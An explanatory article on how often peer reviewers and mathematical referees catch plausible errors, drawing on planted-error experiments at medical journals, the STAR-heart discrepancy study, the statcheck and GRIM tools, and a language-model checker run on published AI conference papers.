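# How well peer reviewers and mathematical referees catch plausible errors

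## What is a reviewer or referee asked to check?

In peer review, outside experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Mathematicians call these experts referees and usually use "reviewing" to mean writing short summaries of published papers. Huisman and Smits (2017), in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, put the number of scientific journals at around 28,000 and their output at 2.5 million articles a year.

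People outside a field rely heavily on the label "peer reviewed". Smith (2006), in *Peer review*, recalls a news editor at the *Financial Times* who, before running a story on a medical paper, wanted to know whether it had passed peer review. The label's value depends partly on how often reviewers catch plausible errors, which are mistakes that a competent reader is likely to accept on a normal reading. Researchers have studied such expert checkers for decades, and their results are now relevant to a newer problem, checking convincing but wrong work by AI systems.

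### From submission to decision

An editor looks at the manuscript first and may reject it without review (a desk rejection). Otherwise the editor sends it to experts in the subject, who each write a report. After reading the reports, the editor rejects the paper, asks the authors to revise and resubmit it or, in exceptional cases, accepts it as it stands. A revised paper may go through several more rounds. Reviewers only advise, and the editor can overrule them.

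Huisman and Smits analysed 3,500 accounts of the review process that authors had submitted to the website SciRev between 2013 and 2016. These contributors volunteered, so the sample is not representative, but it covers every major field. Journals obtained 2.2 reports per manuscript on average, and accepted papers went through about two rounds of review. Authors waited 13 weeks for the first response overall, compared with 8 weeks in medicine and 17 in mathematics and computer science.

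Reviewers spend very little of that time reading. In *Scientific sinkhole* (2023), LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues asked reviewers how long they spend on a manuscript. The 308 who gave usable answers reported a median of 4 hours for a first review, with the middle half between 3 and 6. Reviewing a revised version took 2 hours. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting Balancing Author Satisfaction with Reviewer Needs* (2021) gives figures from Publons, a reviewer-recognition service, of about 5 hours of work within a median of 16.4 days between the invitation and the finished review.

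The work is nearly always unpaid. In the survey by LeBlanc and colleagues, 87.5% of respondents had never received any compensation, not even a discount on publishing fees. Editors also find it increasingly hard to recruit reviewers. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by the standards body NISO of data from the submission system ScholarOne. Silverchair (2026), the company that runs ScholarOne, found that 53% of the reviewers it surveyed use AI for some of their reviewing tasks, mostly without guidance from the publisher. Reviews written in 2026 may therefore differ from those that researchers measured in the 1990s and 2000s.

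For most papers, the reviewer judges the work only from its description in the text, tables and figures. Smith, who edited the medical journal *BMJ* for 13 years, says it is "vanishingly rare" for a reviewer to ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check all the references. The *BMJ* made it a condition of submission that editors could ask for the data behind a study, but they did so once or twice and found the job difficult, expensive and slow. Some journals and leading AI conferences now have authors fill in a checklist on matters such as experimental design and the evaluation of statistical models. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, think that these checklists encourage authors to share code and data, but note that hardly anyone has tested their effect.

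### How mathematics differs

A mathematical paper differs from papers in other fields because the proof on the page is the work itself. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 95 editors and publishers. Several of them compared careful refereeing to repeating an experiment, because a referee who follows every step has reproduced the result. The mathematicians put the average refereeing time at eight to ten hours, compared with two to six in other disciplines. One thought 50 hours on a paper was not unusual, and another had once spent about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing a single paper.

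Because checking a proof takes so much effort, editors in mathematics usually ask for one report on correctness, while editors of medical journals would ask for two or three. But the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) recommends at least three reports, because referees sometimes make mistakes. Publication also takes longer in mathematics, where more than a year typically passes between posting a preprint online and journal publication, compared with under six months in physics.

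The traditional referee judges correctness and importance together. In the early 2000s the top journals began to separate these judgements, as Greiffenhagen describes in a companion article, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023). An editor first asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the result would deserve publication if the proofs were right, which may take half an hour or just five minutes. The paper goes on to technical checking only if the answer is favourable, and somebody else does that checking, often a younger and less busy mathematician. Editors at some of these journals roughly estimate that a paper that gets past the quick opinion has an 80 to 90% chance of acceptance, so its acceptance then depends mainly on whether the proof holds.

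The International Mathematical Union says that editors normally want the referee's opinion on whether a paper is correct, but that the authors are ultimately responsible for its correctness.

### Catching errors is one job among several

Smith names three possible purposes of peer review: selecting the best papers, improving them, and detecting errors or fraud. Journals seldom tell reviewers how to divide their few hours among these jobs, and Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) describe the primary functions of reviewers as "poorly defined" in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. What reviewers are asked to do varies a good deal. *PLOS ONE* asks them to assess only soundness and leaves importance to later readers, whereas a quick opinion mainly assesses importance.

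One editor told Greiffenhagen that mathematics journals turn down papers mostly because they are not interesting enough, and rarely because of mistakes. Authors in the SciRev sample who had revised their papers rated the improvement at 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. They were grading their own manuscripts, so the figure is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers can help an author without finding anything false. A reviewer who misses a serious error may still have given sound advice on whether the paper matters and how to make it clearer. Such advice makes peer review useful, but it doesn't assure readers that a paper has been checked for errors.

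### Four ways for a paper to be wrong

The easiest kind of error to spot in a paper, at least in principle, is an internal inconsistency, meaning two statements that cannot both be true. If a study tested 20 people, it cannot be true that 37% of them improved, since 7 out of 20 is 35% and 8 out of 20 is 40%. A reviewer can check this by division, without the data and with little knowledge of the subject. Statistics offer many such checks. A psychologist who reports a t-test usually gives the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The p-value can be calculated from the other two numbers. A t of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p of about 0.08, so a paper that reports "p < 0.05" with those figures is inconsistent.

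Reviewers can spot a flawed method only to the extent that the authors describe what they did. Suppose the authors compare patients who chose a new drug with patients who declined it. The two groups probably differed from the start, and a reviewer who knows to ask how patients came to be in each group can see the problem in the methods section. But if the authors ran ten analyses and wrote up the one that worked, the reviewer may have no way to tell from the paper that the other nine existed. A specialist in the disease may also miss a misused statistical test, so some journals add a statistical reviewer whose main task is to look for such errors.

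False data, whether from fraud or a spreadsheet error, are the hardest case because a reviewer who sees only the summary tables has almost no evidence to check them against. Careless fabrication sometimes leaves a discrepancy that a reader can catch. Otherwise, as Smith puts it, peer review works on trust and detects fraud only by chance. A mathematician whom Greiffenhagen interviewed made the same point about laboratory science, saying that the reader has to believe, to some extent, that the apparatus worked as described.

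An invalid step in a proof should be the opposite case, because a proof doesn't depend on data missing from the page. For example, an author might cancel the factor x − y from both sides of an equation without ruling out that x equals y. The step does not follow from what came before, so the author has not yet proved the theorem. Mathematicians call this a gap. It may be harmless, if a few extra lines can deal with the case x = y. But the theorem may also be false in that case, which then supplies a counterexample that meets the theorem's hypotheses and breaks its conclusion, so no proof is possible.

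Mathematicians usually leave steps they consider routine out of published proofs, because a proof with every detail written down would be too long for anyone to take in. They also rely on results from other papers. The omitted steps may not be routine to the referee, and they can contain errors.

Some mathematicians want to use computers to catch these hidden errors. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. The ordinary proof first has to be rewritten in that language, with its omitted steps filled in, and a human still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem the author intended. Such checking was not routine for published proofs when Greiffenhagen wrote in 2023.

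### Detection rate and false alarms

The detection rate and the number of false alarms describe how well a checker does. The detection rate is the share of known errors that the checker reports. A false alarm is something correct that the checker reports as an error.

Suppose experimenters plant eight errors in a manuscript, and a reviewer sends back five criticisms. Two identify planted errors, so the detection rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Of the other three, one identifies a real weakness that the experimenters had overlooked, and two are false alarms, meaning that they object to passages with nothing wrong in them. A second reviewer objects to forty passages, including all eight with planted errors, for a detection rate of 100%. But if the other 32 objections are all false alarms, the editor has to sift through forty complaints to find eight good ones, and may reasonably give up. Experimenters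 who counted only the detected errors would rank the second reviewer far above the first.

It is hard to know how many errors an ordinary submission contains, so if a reviewer finds three, nobody knows whether that is all of them or three out of thirty. Aczel and colleagues point out that measuring the quality of a review requires a standard, and that no such standard exists. Editors do grade reviews. One common instrument has them score a report from 1 to 5 on items such as its comments on methodology and its constructiveness, but a reviewer can write a courteous, well-argued report that scores high on most of these items and still miss a fatal error. Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they caught the errors either, since two reviewers can overlook the same one. Reviewers also don't agree much. Across 45 studies that Aczel and colleagues cite, the average correlation between two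 reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they already know what the errors are. The cleanest way is to plant them, as the *BMJ* did in experiments where, by Smith's summary, most reviewers spotted only about a quarter. Experimenters can then give the same manuscript to hundreds of people. But planted errors are guesses at what real ones look like, and may be cruder or subtler than the mistakes authors make unknowingly.

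Errors found after publication are real, and reviewers failed to stop those that were already in the submitted manuscript. A count of these errors gives only a minimum for how many got through, because others have not been found yet. It doesn't give a detection rate, because review reports are mostly confidential and outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes reviewers caught before publication. The count is also lopsided. The mathematicians Greiffenhagen interviewed expected the community to find the mistakes in important papers sooner or later, which leaves open what happens to mistakes in other papers. Researchers can learn more from a paper with a known error by giving it to new readers, which tests them on an error that nobody had to invent.

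Failed replications are the most indirect evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. Replication means repeating a study with new data, whereas reproduction means rerunning the analysis on the original data. When a replication fails, the first team may have used a poor method or had an unlucky sample, or the second team may have made a mistake, and the failure alone does not show which. An unlucky sample gives a reviewer nothing in the manuscript to object to. A failed replication therefore counts against the original reviewers only to the extent that a careful reader of the manuscript could have foreseen it.

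## How many planted errors do reviewers find?

In experiments at medical journals, the average reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors planted in a manuscript. In one test with deliberately subtle errors, the average was below a fifth. Most of the experimenters were studying something else, such as whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote the paper, and planted errors so they could measure the quality of a review by counting how many it caught.

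### Three experiments from the 1990s

Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson (1994), in *Multiple blinded reviews of the same two manuscripts*, tested whether language and the referee's background affect the assessment by sending Scandinavian referees two invented papers with common methodological flaws. Some copies were in English and others in the referee's own language, and referees tended to judge the English version more favourably. Later experiments measure detection rates better because the experimenters counted how many errors from a fixed list each reviewer reported.

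Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed and added eight weaknesses in its method, analysis and interpretation. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, of whom 221 (53%) returned a report. On average, reviewers found 2 of the 8 weaknesses (25%). Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports affected how many they found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

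One group received the manuscript in the journal's usual way and did not know that a study was under way. Aczel and colleagues point out that people may behave differently in an experiment, which is a general weakness of peer review trials. In this study, the experimenters found no significant difference between any of the groups, so the low average is unlikely to be due to participants making less effort because the task was artificial.

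Reviewers varied widely around the average. Martyn, one of the three experimenters, later described the study in *Peer review: some questions from Socrates*, an imaginary conversation between an editor and Socrates. In that account, a few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more commented on one or two, and "quite a lot" found none.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a placebo-controlled trial in which intravenous propranolol relieved migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied identified, on average, about a third of the major errors and just under a quarter of the minor ones, and 68% did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Reviewers could have noticed this without the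 raw data, by comparing the results with the conclusions.

### The *BMJ* training trial

The largest of these experiments, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training helps. It used three published papers, all describing randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, on topics relevant to every branch of medicine, such as medical records. The experimenters disguised the papers by changing the titles and removing the authors' names and study locations, then added nine major and five minor errors to each.

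Just under half of the 1,256 reviewers considered for the trial agreed to take part, and 607 entered it. Everyone received the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group got nothing. The second paper came two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that. Two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer was in counted the errors noted in each report, and their counts agreed closely.

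*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29%, 30% and 33%. Reviewers did worse on the minor errors. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals, reports that 418 to 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found on average between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five minor errors. Individual results again varied widely. Nearly a quarter of reviewers in this test found one major error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026).

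The slight rise from the first paper to the third is weak evidence that reviewers improved with practice. Reviewers who dropped out after one review had found 2.11 major errors on average, against 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages come from a somewhat stronger group. The errors may also have been easier to spot in some papers than in others.

In all three papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide which patients get the new treatment. If a doctor can predict or influence the next assignment, healthier patients may end up in one group, which may make the treatment look better than it is. Reviewers of clinical trials learn early to look for this problem, but more than 60% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection failed to mention it.

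Schroter and colleagues warn editors about errors "concerned with the context of study", which reviewers were especially likely to miss. A reader can judge the randomisation from the methods section, but may need to know the surrounding research to see that, for example, a study was poorly justified. The experimenters chose topics of general medical interest so that no reviewer would be completely unfamiliar with them. But few of the reviewers can have been specialists in those topics, and specialists might have caught more of these errors.

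### What training changed

Training helped for a while. The table gives the average number of major errors found, out of nine, on the two papers that reviewers received after the training period.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, reviewers with the self-taught package found one more major error than the control group, a sizeable gain on a base of about two. They took only slightly longer. Bruce and colleagues report average reviewing times of 117 minutes with training and 109 without.

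By the third paper, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant once the experimenters adjusted for each reviewer's starting level and the number of comparisons. The trained reviewers' averages did not fall, so forgetting does not explain the smaller gap. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more, perhaps through practice or because its weaker members had left, but the data do not show which. Houghton writes that training brought no significant improvement, which is true of the third paper but not the second.

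The effect on reviewers' recommendations lasted longer. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right verdict for papers this bad. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended it, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the control group. On the third, 91% of the self-taught group and 74% of the control group recommended it.

The experimenters still decided against recommending the training to journals. Editors graded the reports on a five-point scale, and the self-taught group's advantage on the second paper was 0.29, below the 0.4 that the experimenters had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile difference. Even the best group missed almost two thirds of the major errors. Earlier observational research had linked better reviewing to extended training in epidemiology and statistics, and Schroter and colleagues suggested trying something between a one-day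 workshop and a year of postgraduate study.

### Do reviewers stop once they have grounds to reject?

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, because someone who has found three fatal flaws may reasonably think that the editor has heard enough. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described doing this in a letter to *Times Higher Education* (2015). She had unknowingly been a reviewer in the *BMJ*'s eight-error test. She told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if they wanted a fuller report, but they never asked. She was sure that many others would also "hole the paper below the waterline" in a quick paragraph and get on with their work. She thought that reviewing was a matter of interpretation and judgement, and that the journal was wrong to treat it as a technical exercise in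 spotting errors.

The objection is a good one, and Schroter and colleagues concede that some reviewers in their trial may have stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejection. Every detection rate in these experiments is therefore a minimum for what reviewers noticed or could have noticed. It is harder to say how much higher the true rate might be, but Greenhalgh's own case doesn't suggest that it is much higher. If the three flaws she reported were all among the eight planted ones, she reported more than the average reviewer even though she stopped early. Reviewers who found one error or none can hardly have stopped because they had found enough.

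The reviewers' recommendations offer a better test of whether early stopping is the main reason for the low counts. A reviewer who wants a paper revised has to tell the authors what to fix, and one who recommends acceptance believes that little needs fixing, so neither has much reason to hold back a serious error. If early stopping were the main reason, these reviewers should have reported more errors than those who rejected the paper.

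They reported fewer. In the *BMJ* trial, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of the others, and the others also found fewer errors overall. Baxt and colleagues broke down their results by recommendation:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |
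| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |

Taken together, the 82 reviewers who recommended revision or acceptance, about 41% of all who gave a recommendation, found 27% of the major errors. Early stopping cannot easily explain that figure, and it cannot explain why so many reviewers were willing to see a paper with ten major errors published, at least after revision.

The 117 rejecting reviewers may well have noticed more than the 39% of errors they listed, and this comparison doesn't rule that out. People who notice more errors are more likely to reject, so the two groups would differ even if every rejecting reviewer had stopped listing errors early. But if each of them had noticed all ten major errors, the average across all reviewers would still be only about 70%. A realistic allowance for early stopping would raise the average by much less.

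Greenhalgh is more convincing in arguing that an editor can reject a hopeless paper without a complete list of its faults. Most reviewers in the *BMJ* trial reached the right verdict after finding about a third of the faults or fewer. In the control group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. If two such reviewers worked independently, the chance that neither would recommend rejection is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%.

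That is reassuring only for papers with as many major errors as these. With nine in a manuscript, a reviewer has nine chances to become suspicious, but a careful author's paper may have just one. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it, two independent reviewers will both miss it 49% of the time, and three will all miss it 34% of the time. The real figures depend heavily on the error. Two reviewers are quite likely to catch an error like biased randomisation, whereas a second reviewer helps little with one that hardly anyone notices. Reviewers may also read a cleaner paper more closely, since they don't run into obvious faults on the first page. We can't tell from these experiments, because every manuscript contained at least five planted errors.

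### A newer test with subtler errors

Few studies since 2015 have tested human reviewers with planted errors. The clearest newer result comes from *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, a surgical journal. *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that, between June 2014 and August 2015, reviewers for the journal received an invented manuscript with five subtle errors. One version named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. The other was identical but gave no names.

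The experimenters, led by the surgeon Kanu Okike, tried to keep the test realistic. They told reviewers that a study would take place in the coming year and let them opt out, but did not say which manuscript belonged to it. The trial's registry entry, the University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, explains that the team did not register the study in advance in case reviewers came across the entry. The team chose a form of operating-room team training as the manuscript's topic so that no reviewer could immediately put the invented findings into practice.

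The 62 reviewers who saw the famous authors' names and the 57 who did not found equally few of the five planted errors, on average less than one, Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). Okike's team had predicted that reviewers who saw the names would find fewer. An earlier test at the same journal and another orthopaedic journal also found averages below one error per reviewer.

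These are the lowest detection rates in any of the experiments, but also the hardest to interpret. Okike made the errors subtle so that they would not spoil the overall impression of the paper, and suggested that reviewers may have been "focusing on larger issues as opposed to typos". If some of the five errors were little more than slips, a sensible reviewer might have noticed them and not thought them worth mentioning. But errors that leave a paper looking sound are closer to the plausible errors that matter most, which a manuscript with nine serious flaws represents poorly.

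Reviewers who saw the names were 19 percentage points more likely to recommend acceptance, although they had found no fewer errors. Godlee and colleagues had found the opposite effect. Their reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection when they did not know who the authors were, again with no difference in the errors found. Reviewers' recommendations evidently depend on a good deal besides the faults in the report.

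Planted errors have also been used to teach peer review. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, gave 78 neurology residents (doctors in specialist training) five manuscripts, each with ten deliberate errors. They scored the reviews for general quality, not by how many of the errors the residents found. More recent work has used planted errors to test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71.

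### How much depends on the choice of errors and reviewers

The results are harder to compare than a shared percentage scale suggests, because each team decided for itself what to plant.

| Experiment | Planted errors | Reviewers | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses in a real paper | 221 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major errors in an invented paper | 203 | about 34% |
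| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major errors in each of three real papers | 418 to 522 per paper | 29 to 33% |
| Okike and colleagues | 5 subtle errors in an invented paper | 119 | under 20% |

An experimenter could get almost any detection rate by making the planted errors more or less obvious, so the agreement between the three higher results is less impressive than it looks. Those results do show that reviewers miss most of the errors that people who run medical journals regard as serious, but they don't give the detection rate for authors' own mistakes.

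Conditions in the *BMJ* trial could have raised or lowered the number of errors found. The reviewers were unpaid, knew that the papers were part of a study, and spent about two hours on each, half the time that reviewers in the survey by LeBlanc and colleagues reported for a normal first review. But knowing that somebody would examine their reviews may have made them more careful. Some searched the literature and discovered that the manuscript came from a published article. A few of these assumed it must therefore be good, while others realised it had been altered and looked harder.

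In both *BMJ* experiments, about half of the invited reviewers declined or never replied, and in the training trial those who left early had found fewer errors. If the people who never took part resembled those who left, the published averages overstate how many planted errors the journal's reviewers as a whole would find.

All of these counts come from medical journals, and most of the manuscripts described clinical trials, which follow a more standard design than most research. The larger experiments are also more than twenty years old. Since then, many medical journals have endorsed CONSORT, a list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, first published in 1996 and revised several times. Authors who follow it have to describe the randomisation, which gives reviewers more to check. But authors don't always follow it. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT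 compliance* cites an analysis of 463 abstracts from five leading journals that found 67% adherence. That paper, written in 2026, still relies on the *BMJ* trial for its account of how well reviewers detect errors.

The experimenters also counted only the planted errors that reviewers found. They did not report how many of the reviewers' other criticisms were false alarms, which makes the benefit of training harder to interpret. Every manuscript in the *BMJ* trial deserved rejection, so a reviewer who simply became harsher would have looked better. Trained reviewers may have learned to recognise bad methods, or they may have learned to complain more, which would catch more planted errors by chance. If one of the three papers had been sound, the experimenters could have checked whether trained reviewers wanted to reject it too.

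## How many errors remain in papers that passed review?

Researchers can also test readers on real errors in published papers. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) did this in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, using a paper with unusually many errors. That paper described STAR-heart, a study of stem cells for chronic heart failure that compared 191 treated patients with 200 controls. It passed peer review in 2010. After critics complained, the journal reassessed it, had the statistics reviewed again and let it stand.

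Cole's team already knew of 37 discrepancies in the paper. They approached 343 people at conferences and workplaces, and 260 agreed to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures. These readers found two more, for a total of 39. On average, each reader found 4.7% of the discrepancies (474 detections out of a possible 10,140). The best reader found 26, and 62% of readers found none.

Readers needed no knowledge of cardiology to spot many of the discrepancies. The paper reported that 18.1% of the 200 controls had a lesion in a particular coronary artery, which is impossible because 36 patients would be 18.0% and 37 would be 18.5%. Another table gave the controls' oxygen uptake as 1,546 ml per minute at the start and 1,539 later, a change of −7, but listed the change as −29.3. None of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale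 that runs from 1 to 4.

Discrepancies can have innocent causes. If one control had no angiogram, the percentage would be 36 out of 199, or 18.1%, and the only mistake would be not mentioning the missing patient. The authors might also have averaged the change in oxygen uptake over only the patients they measured twice. A reader who finds a discrepancy can conclude that the report is wrong or incomplete, but can't tell from the discrepancy alone where the problem is.

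### Would experienced reviewers have done better?

Half of Cole's readers were medical students, and the median recorded reading time was 20 minutes, far less than a reviewer spends on a manuscript. Readers who were not students found more discrepancies, though their median was also zero. Even those who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

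Many readers did not do quite what they were asked. Only 30% said afterwards that they had searched both of the paper's main tables for discrepancies. Others had compared the two groups of patients or thought about the conclusions, as people normally do when they read a trial. The 4.7% therefore suggests that ordinary reading leaves arithmetic unchecked, even with a warning, but it is a poor estimate of what a determined checker would find.

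Members of the team had publicly criticised STAR-heart before, and they wanted journals to tell readers about known discrepancies, so they had some interest in a low score. But they scored generously. A reader who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for all of that type in the table. They also dropped most cases where the paper had not marked a significant result as significant, after their own peer reviewers pointed out that these did not fit the definition of a discrepancy.

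### Checking the arithmetic by computer

The program statcheck automates this kind of checking for psychology articles, which usually report statistical tests in a standard format. It searches an article for results in that format, recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, and flags those that don't match. It allows for rounding. For example, it accepts "p < .05" for a reported t of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives a p just under .05.

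Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program could extract about 258,000 p-values from 16,695 of the articles. They distinguished ordinary inconsistencies from gross ones, where the recalculated p-value changes whether the result is significant at the .05 level.

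| | Inconsistent | Grossly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

Some of these flags are false alarms. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data violate a test's assumptions, often have to correct the p-value upwards. If they print the corrected p-value beside the original degrees of freedom, statcheck reports a mismatch even though the correction was right. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, complained that statcheck had flagged 18 results in one of his own papers, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In a second paper, 1 flag was a real mistake and 16 were false alarms. None of the five real mistakes changed whether a result was significant. Schmidt also pointed out that statcheck does not flag a paper for omitting a correction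 it needed.

Nuijten and colleagues argued that such corrections are too rare to matter, because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of the best-known one. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his own computer. His collection is not a random sample, and his experiments were of a type that often needs corrections, so statcheck probably performs close to its worst on his papers.

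A fairer test used 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand. Statcheck flagged 56 of the 775 p-values it could read. Eleven of these were properly corrected p-values, and another eleven were printed as "p = .000", which is formally impossible but harmless. The rate of inconsistencies was 7.2% by statcheck and 4.3% by hand, but the rates of gross inconsistencies were almost the same, at 1.0% and 0.9%. The finding that about one article in eight contains a gross inconsistency is therefore more reliable than the better-known finding that half contain any inconsistency.

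*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which the program statcheck caught more than 83% of inconsistencies and correctly passed more than 96% of consistent results. These rates still allow many false alarms because most p-values are correct. If 43 out of 1,000 p-values are wrong, a program that catches 83% of the wrong ones and passes 96% of the correct ones will flag 36 wrong values and 38 correct ones.

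Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). Authors may check disappointing results more carefully, some may deliberately round p-values down, or journals may prefer papers in which an error produced a significant result. The effect on the literature as a whole was small. Authors reported 76.6% of results as significant, and recalculation gave 74.4%.

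One of statcheck's developers wrote on the LSE Impact Blog (2018) that most of the inconsistencies were small and probably came from copying and pasting. But anyone can see them without the raw data, and peer review still did not filter them out. They are also preventable. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* found that inconsistencies fell faster at two journals that adopted the program than at two similar journals that did not.

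The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is possible when people answer in whole numbers, as on a scale from 1 to 7. It can be done by hand. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, gives the example of 25 people whose reported average mood is 6.98. Their answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so no set of answers can produce 6.98. The 18.1% in STAR-heart is impossible for the same reason. When 100 or more people answer a single question, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test can't detect anything. A failed test usually points to carelessness and rarely to dishonesty.

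### Mistakes in published AI papers

Statcheck and GRIM check only a few kinds of number. A language model can also check definitions, captions and proofs. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal *TMLR*. The model first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs, and tables that contradict the text. A second pass tried to remove false alarms. The instructions excluded matters of judgement, such as novelty or the choice of experiments.

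The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and only 19 of the 2,500 papers had no flags. Slightly more than half of the flags were for mathematics or formulas. The team examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. Some false alarms came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case, the conversion software dropped a square-root sign, and the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the original.

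To find out how much the checker missed, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-written. The checker caught 60% of them. If both rates held for authors' own mistakes, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

The team judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive. That share is higher than in a typical paper because the team drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake. Across the whole sample, the checker flagged at least one such mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of *TMLR* papers. "Substantive" is a weaker label than "major" in the planted-error experiments, since it covers anything that might change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious.

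The errors varied widely in severity. One paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, which the team called minor. Another claimed to prove that a certain neural network always assigns different representations to different graphs. The human checker disproved the theorem with two graphs, each made of two unconnected points, to which the network assigns the same representation. In a third paper, a proof compared a policy that always takes one particular action with a policy that chooses at random from a continuous range. The proof relied on a ratio of probabilities that does not exist here, because the random policy gives any single action a probability of zero. That mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

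### Why a rising count need not mean worse review

The average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Reviewers have had far more to read, which may explain the increase. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

But the number of mistakes in print depends on both how many the authors submit and how many the reviewers catch. Suppose NeurIPS reviewers removed a third of all mistakes in both years. If submissions averaged 5.7 mistakes in the first year and about 8.9 in the second, the published papers would average 3.8 and 5.9. Bianchi and colleagues did not examine the submitted versions, so we can't tell from their counts how much of the increase came from the submissions and how much from the reviewing.

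Papers may also contain more material that could be wrong. NeurIPS began to require appendices in the same file as the paper only in 2024, which gave the checker more to read in the later years. The team reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, and the count still rose. But those pages may contain more formulas than they used to, and the study counts mistakes per paper, not per formula.

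Of the psychology journals that Nuijten and colleagues examined, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with at least one inconsistency, at 57.6%, but one of the lowest rates per p-value, because its articles reported more tests. As the number of tests per article grew over the years, the share of its articles with an inconsistency rose while the rate per p-value fell.

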